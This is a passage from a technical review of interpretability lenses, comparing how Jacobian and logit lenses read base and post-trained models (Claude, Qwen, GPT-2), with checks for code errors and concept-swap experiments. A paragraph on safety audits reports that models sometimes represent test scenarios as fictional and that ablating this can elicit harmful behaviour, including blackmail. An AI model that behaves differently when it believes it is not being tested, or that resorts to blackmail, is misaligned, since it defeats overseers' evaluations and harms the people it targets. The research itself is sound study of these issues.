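To separate these effects, researchers can fit a lens on each of two models and apply both lenses to both models. Write $R_{ij}$ for a score obtained when lens $i$ reads model $j$, with $B$ for the base model and $A$ for the assistant. The difference between the two models, each read with its own lens, splits into two parts:

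$$R_{AA} - R_{BB} = (R_{BA} - R_{BB}) + (R_{AA} - R_{BA})$$

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the activations while keeping the base lens, and the second measures the effect of changing the lens while keeping the assistant's activations. Going through $R_{AB}$ instead gives another valid split. If the two splits differ a lot, we can't cleanly separate the effects of the lens and the activations.

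In this invented example, each number is the number of prompts, out of 100, on which "unsafe" appears in the top five words.

| What post-training changed | Base lens, base model | Base lens, assistant | Assistant's lens, base model | Assistant's lens, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 10 | 50 | 12 | 55 |
| Later layers | 10 | 12 | 50 | 55 |
| Direction used for "unsafe" | 50 | 12 | 10 | 55 |

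Reading each model only with its own lens gives a rise from 10 to 55 whether the activations or the later layers changed. The other two cells, where each model is read with the other's lens, distinguish these cases. If the activations changed, the base lens also shows most of the rise. If the later layers changed, the assistant's lens produces "unsafe" even from the base model's activations. A Jacobian lens summarises what the later layers do, so this second result still reflects a real change in the assistant, but it would be wrong to say that the assistant has started to represent danger at the layer being read.

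If post-training moved "unsafe" to another direction and the later layers adapted, the base lens shows a fall from 50 to 12. A researcher using only that lens might conclude that the assistant no longer represents danger there, even though the lens fitted on the assistant detects "unsafe" slightly more often than before.

Each lens should include the output head of the model it was fitted on, because otherwise the head becomes a third factor. Researchers should fit both lenses on the same texts so that only the model differs. They also need at least two lenses per model, fitted on separate samples, to measure the refit baseline.

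The studies above cover only parts of this design. Belrose and colleagues applied two sets of maps to one model, Vicuna, while Dalton applied one lens to several checkpoints. The public Olmo 3 collection described earlier has a lens for each of 24 checkpoints, so anyone could run the full design on pairs of them without fitting a new lens.

### Base and post-trained Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compare a post-trained Claude model with its base model and find that post-training adds the assistant's reactions to the readouts. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout has "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's has "pain", "now" and "feels".

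They write that they applied the lens "identically to both" models, which could mean that they used one shared lens or that they fitted a separate lens to each model in the same way. A shared lens would fill two cells of the design, and separate lenses would fill the two cells where each model has its own. Neither would be enough to tell a change in the activations from a change in the lens or its fit.

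In one experiment, they asked the post-trained and base models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested 40 concepts. The concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial for both models. "Damn" reached the top five in 82% of trials for the post-trained model and 30% for the base model, and words beginning with "fail" did so in 93% and 17%, respectively. The lens found the forbidden concept in both models while they copied the same sentence, so a generally poor fit is unlikely to explain the differences for "damn" and the "fail" words.

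The lens may still fit particular words poorly, so the base model's activations might contain a similar signal that the lens doesn't turn into "damn". However, neither "damn" nor the failure words appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept, so the lens doesn't simply favour these words on every prompt. Reading the base model with a lens fitted on the post-trained model would show whether the signal is already there.

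The control is weaker in an experiment on bereavement. In nine prompts, the user mentions a recent loss while asking for practical help. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" rank at the top in both models during the response, but they appear more strongly in the post-trained model during the user's message. This shows that the lens can find these words in the base model at positions in the response. It doesn't guarantee a good readout during the user's message, because in Dalton's test the same combination of lens and head worked at one position and failed a few tokens earlier.

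### The same recipe on Qwen

A lens fitted on one model isn't useful on an unrelated model. The two models' residual streams may have different widths, and even when the widths match, the dimensions don't correspond. Researchers can reuse only the fitting procedure, so Nanda's team had to fit a new Jacobian lens for its replication on Qwen 3.6 27B.

The multilingual result was replicated on Qwen, where the team mostly used 25 fitting texts, compared with 1,000 for Claude. If the texts are independent, sampling noise should be about 6 times larger with 25 ($\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$). The replication suggests that the result doesn't depend on Claude or on a particular fitting sample.

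The multihop result didn't carry over to Qwen, where swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate. Noise alone doesn't readily explain this, because it should affect the directions for intermediates and answers alike. To test Nanda's suggestion that the questions were too easy, one could use the same lens with harder questions that have less regular relations. Repeating the original questions with a lens fitted on 1,000 texts would test whether the small sample mattered.

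The replication does not show how well a tuned lens would work on Qwen or how much the Qwen readouts depend on the Pile. It used a different model, different fitting text and a different amount of text from the Claude study, so we can't yet attribute the multihop disagreement to the model.

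## What checks separate a property of the model from a property of the lens?

A surprising readout may come from a programming mistake or a badly chosen score rather than from the model. In a small 2026 experiment, the author tried several checks for this and reported what each one changed. The experiment compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. The author applied both lenses to 60 held-out prompts at 11 layers and scored each lens at each layer by the median rank it gave to the model's own top next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers.

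The author is a self-described beginner, neither an AI researcher nor a developer, and used AI to help write all the code, so checking the code matters more than usual.

### Is the code right?

With $J$ set to the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens should give the same output as the logit lens. In the GPT-2 test, the largest difference between them was zero. This check catches errors in the steps after the matrix multiplication, such as a missing normalisation, as long as the two lenses run on separate code. It can't catch errors in $J$ itself. For example, it is easy to store $J$ with its rows and columns swapped, but the identity matrix is the same either way, so the check would still pass.

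The second check compares the computed derivatives with a direct measurement. One adds a small multiple $\epsilon$ of a direction $u$ to the activation, runs the rest of the model $f$, and does the same with the multiple subtracted:

$$J u \approx \frac{f(h+\epsilon u) - f(h-\epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian for a single text, before averaging. For $f(h) = h^3$ at $h = 1$ with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 3.0001, and the true derivative is 3. The GPT-2 author found a maximum relative error below one in a million, using 64-bit numbers. This precision matters because the formula subtracts two nearly equal values. The more common 32-bit format stores numbers near 3,000 in steps of about 0.00024, so rounding could change a true difference of 0.001 by almost a quarter.

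Finite-difference checks detect swapped rows and columns and any path through the model that the backward pass omits. They also wrongly flag errors in lenses that alter the derivative on purpose, such as the frozen-attention version and the R-lens. Testing those lenses requires forward runs that hold fixed the same quantities the lens does.

Neither check covers the averaging. Even if the derivatives are correct for every text, the average can weight the positions wrongly or include the last token by mistake. Fitting a lens on the same texts as a published one and comparing the matrices would catch such errors. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda also recommends testing the finished lens on prompts with known intermediates and reading some of the results, especially if a coding agent wrote the software. The prompts have to suit the model, because a lens can't show an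 intermediate that the model never computes. The GPT-2 author didn't run this kind of test.

### A score that filler words can win

The first GPT-2 lens used only 30 fitting sequences, so the author refitted it on 150 and then tried several other changes.

| Change | Result for the Jacobian lens | Layers won |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 sequences) | ranks in the thousands in early layers | 0 of 11 |
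| 150 sequences | essentially the same | 0 of 11 |
| Skip the first 16 tokens in fitting | early-layer rank falls from 8,320 to 1,937 | 0 of 11 |
| Skip the first 32 tokens | early-layer rank falls to 408 | 0 of 11 |
| Subtract a constant shared by both lenses | first-layer rank worsens from 2,759 to 40,992 | 0 of 11 |
| Keep only the largest 1% of matrix entries | only filler words in the top five | 7 of 11 |
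| Use GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | first-layer rank 221, against 220 for the logit lens | 1 of 23 |

The single win on GPT-2 medium is doubtful because a rank of 221 is worse than 220. Skipping the first tokens improved the early ranks about twentyfold, but a similar exclusion made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5. The rank was still falling steeply between 16 and 32 skipped tokens, so the author may not have reached the best setting.

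Reading the tokens showed that removing all but the largest entries had only appeared to succeed. The top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts. The surviving entries belonged to two residual stream dimensions that earlier research had found to have extreme values in GPT-2.

A short calculation shows why such a matrix gives nearly the same words for every prompt. Suppose all the surviving entries lie in column $k$, and call that column $a$. Then

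$$J h = h_k\,a,$$

where $h_k$ is the activation's value in dimension $k$. Normalisation removes the size of $h_k$, so the readout is the same for every activation in which $h_k$ has the same sign. A matrix with a single surviving row has the same problem. With two surviving columns, the readout also depends on the ratio between two values, which would allow a few different words to come first.

A fixed list of filler tokens can outscore a lens because the model's own top next token is often a comma or a common word. GPT-2's final normalisation also favours common words in both lenses. It adds a learned vector $\beta$, so every readout includes the scores $W_U\beta$ regardless of the prompt. The author found a correlation of 0.656 between these scores and the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting them worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so its good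 rank there came largely from a preference for common words.

The same correction moved the Jacobian lens to 40,992 in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A random order would give a median of about 25,000, so something must be pushing the right tokens down. It may be another constant. If $\bar h$ is the average activation, then

$$J h = J\bar h + J(h - \bar h),$$

and the first term is also the same for every prompt. Subtracting $W_U\beta$ doesn't remove it.

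Measuring the whole constant part of a lens's scores directly is safer. This means averaging the scores over many unrelated prompts, ranking the tokens by that average, and testing this fixed list on the same prompts as the lens. A lens that can't beat its own fixed list gives no evidence about individual prompts. The GPT-2 results don't include this test, but its outcome can be roughly estimated. About a hundred common words and punctuation marks make up half of ordinary English text, so a list sorted by frequency should give a median rank of around 100 or better. The logit lens's median rank of 43 at the first layer is in that range, while the Jacobian lens's best early-layer figure, 408, is worse. In the earliest layers, comparing the two lenses may therefore mostly show which has the more useful constant part.

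These content checks also have gaps. Correcting for frequency penalises a lens when the right answer is a common word. Interpreting the tokens is subjective, because a reader can often find a link between a prompt and a plausible word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report some readouts they can't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they fail to recognise.

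A fixed list also misses words that appear only because of the prompt's wording. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to concentrate on a concept, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens often showed a matching word, such as "orange", and almost never did so without the instruction. But when the prompt mentioned the concept without asking the model to think about it, the lens still ranked the word first on most trials, only a little less often than with the instruction. Without this condition, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of the wording for deliberate control. Instructions do have some effect, though, because the word ranked first much less often when the model was told that the concept was irrelevant than when the prompt only mentioned it.

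### Was next-token prediction the right test?

Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of their three lenses at predicting next tokens, so even a flawless comparison on this task would be weak evidence against it. The main GPT-2 result therefore agrees with the original paper more than it contradicts it.

The author also tested predictions of tokens one to five positions ahead, which seems fairer to a lens that counts effects on later positions. At layer 9, the Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats (units of natural logarithm) at every distance, meaning it gave the right tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability. A uniform guess over the vocabulary has a loss of 10.8 nats. The Jacobian lens did worse than that unless the logit lens typically gave the right tokens a probability of 6% or more, which is unlikely several tokens ahead.

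A lens that does worse than a uniform guess puts too much probability on wrong answers. Comparing ranks, or rescaling the scores before computing probabilities, would show whether the lens's output contains useful information despite its overconfidence.

The experiment is a good reason not to use this Jacobian lens to predict GPT-2's next tokens, but it doesn't test whether the lens finds hidden intermediates. Both models are small and old, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result may not carry over to newer models.

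### What ablations and swaps leave open

A direction for filler, such as commas, is less likely to pass a causal test, because it shouldn't turn one country's capital into another's. Gurnee and colleagues made the test stricter by using the same swap on several questions. After they swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Pushing the model towards one word could not have produced all three answers. In the country tests, 42 of 48 swaps put the new country's answer first.

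None of the 48 swaps with number words did. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the lens's directions or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

Even a successful swap doesn't show that the model has no other record of the concept. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked, the model identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The swap must have left some of the model's information about the language unchanged.

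Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of a concept's effect depends on lens directions. They built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same unstated intermediate concept, and split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer on 61% of 90 two-step questions. Swapping the lens directions themselves succeeded on 60%, and swapping the remainder on 28%. When the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder succeeded on only 6%, which suggests that the remainder acts mainly by changing those coordinates in later layers.

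This is good evidence that the lens directions are close to ones the model uses. In a related experiment, the model named something it had thought of. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but the researchers scaled all changes to the same size before comparing them. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so the scaling enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. Changes to the J-space part succeeded on 59% of trials, and changes to the remainder on 5%. The J-space part is therefore far more effective for its length, but the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

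The split also depends on the lens. A lens fitted on other text would divide the same vectors differently, but it might pass the same causal tests. In an invented two-dimensional example, later layers detect a concept along $(1, 0)$. Lens A assigns the concept the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, and lens B assigns it $(0.8, -0.6)$. The cosine between these directions is only 0.28, yet a step of length 1 along either one raises the amount later layers detect by 0.8, and ablating either one from the activation $(1, 0)$ lowers that amount from 1 to 0.36. The lenses can still give the same activation different scores for the concept. For $(0, 1)$, lens A gives 0.6 and lens B gives −0.6.

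This example also illustrates why Nanda expects errors in lens directions to harm interventions more than readouts. Ablation along lens A's direction removes only part of the concept. Removing all of it would require subtracting 1.25 units along that direction instead of 0.8, which would leave the activation at $(0, -0.75)$. That removes the concept but also introduces an unrelated change that may affect the model's answer.

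Running the same swaps with lenses fitted on different corpora would test how much this matters in practice. Gurnee et al. compare swaps across lens types and ablations across amounts of text, but report no comparison of swaps across corpora. He et al., who fitted the English and Chinese lenses, leave activation patching (changing activations to see what they cause) to future work.

A test that compares lenses by swapping concepts should use swaps of equal size and include a refit baseline. If English and Chinese lenses swapped London for Paris equally well, the English lens's success would be no reason to trust its readout over the Chinese lens's when the two readouts differ on language. If one lens worked much better, its directions would probably be closer to those the model uses.

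The same problem affects safety audits. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model sometimes represented a test scenario as "fake" or "fictional", and that ablating these representations could bring out harmful behaviour. Nanda points out that the ablation may just stop the model from writing such words, which then affects what it writes next. He still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never resorted to blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. Blocking the words in the output while leaving the activations alone would help separate the two effects. To check the lens itself, Nanda and colleagues propose varying how often the fitting corpus discusses oversight and testing whether signs of evaluation awareness change when the activations stay the same.

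### Finding the same layers without a lens

Some evidence doesn't require a fitted lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it completes with 49. In the Jacobian lens, the intermediate result 21 first reaches the top rank around layer 71 of 100. The next intermediate result, 42, follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers.

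They then looked for the same steps using average activations. Let $\mu_v$ be the average activation over many prompts in which the first sum equals $v$. At one layer at a time, they changed the activation to

$$h' = h + \mu_v - \mu_{21}$$

and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. With $v = 30$, for example, the new answer should be $30 \times 2 + 7 = 67$. They did the same for 42 and for 49.

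Nanda considers this significant corroboration because a method that doesn't use the Jacobian lens finds the same bands of layers. The original paper confirms his description. Changing 21 redirects the answer around layer 71 and has no effect at earlier or later layers. Changing 42 redirects it around layer 79, and changing 49 does so only in the last few layers.

Average differences can include more than the intended number. If every prompt in the averages also multiplied by 2 and added 7, a first sum of 30 would always come with a final answer of 67, so the difference would contain that answer too. But a vector containing the answer should work best near the end of the model, where changing 21 had no effect, so the answer probably doesn't explain the result.

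The precision is limited because Gurnee and colleagues sampled only 25 layers, about four points apart on their scale, so the gap between 21 and 42 is only two sampled layers. The experiment also covers only one arithmetic prompt on one model. Agreement about depth doesn't show that the two methods find the same directions. Measuring the cosine between the average differences and the corresponding lens directions would test that.

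Lens readouts become meaningful around layer 38, and a separate experiment shows that something in the model also changes there. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names' input vectors, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the blend. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This doesn't show that earlier layers lack concepts, because the lens may fail to read concepts that are there.

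Average differences could also help show why Nanda's team failed to replicate the arithmetic results on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda suggests the reason may have been experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities. If using average differences to change the intermediate results redirected Qwen's answers at successive layers, the model would be computing the steps and the lens would be missing them. If the changes had no effect at any layer, Qwen might be solving the sums in another way.
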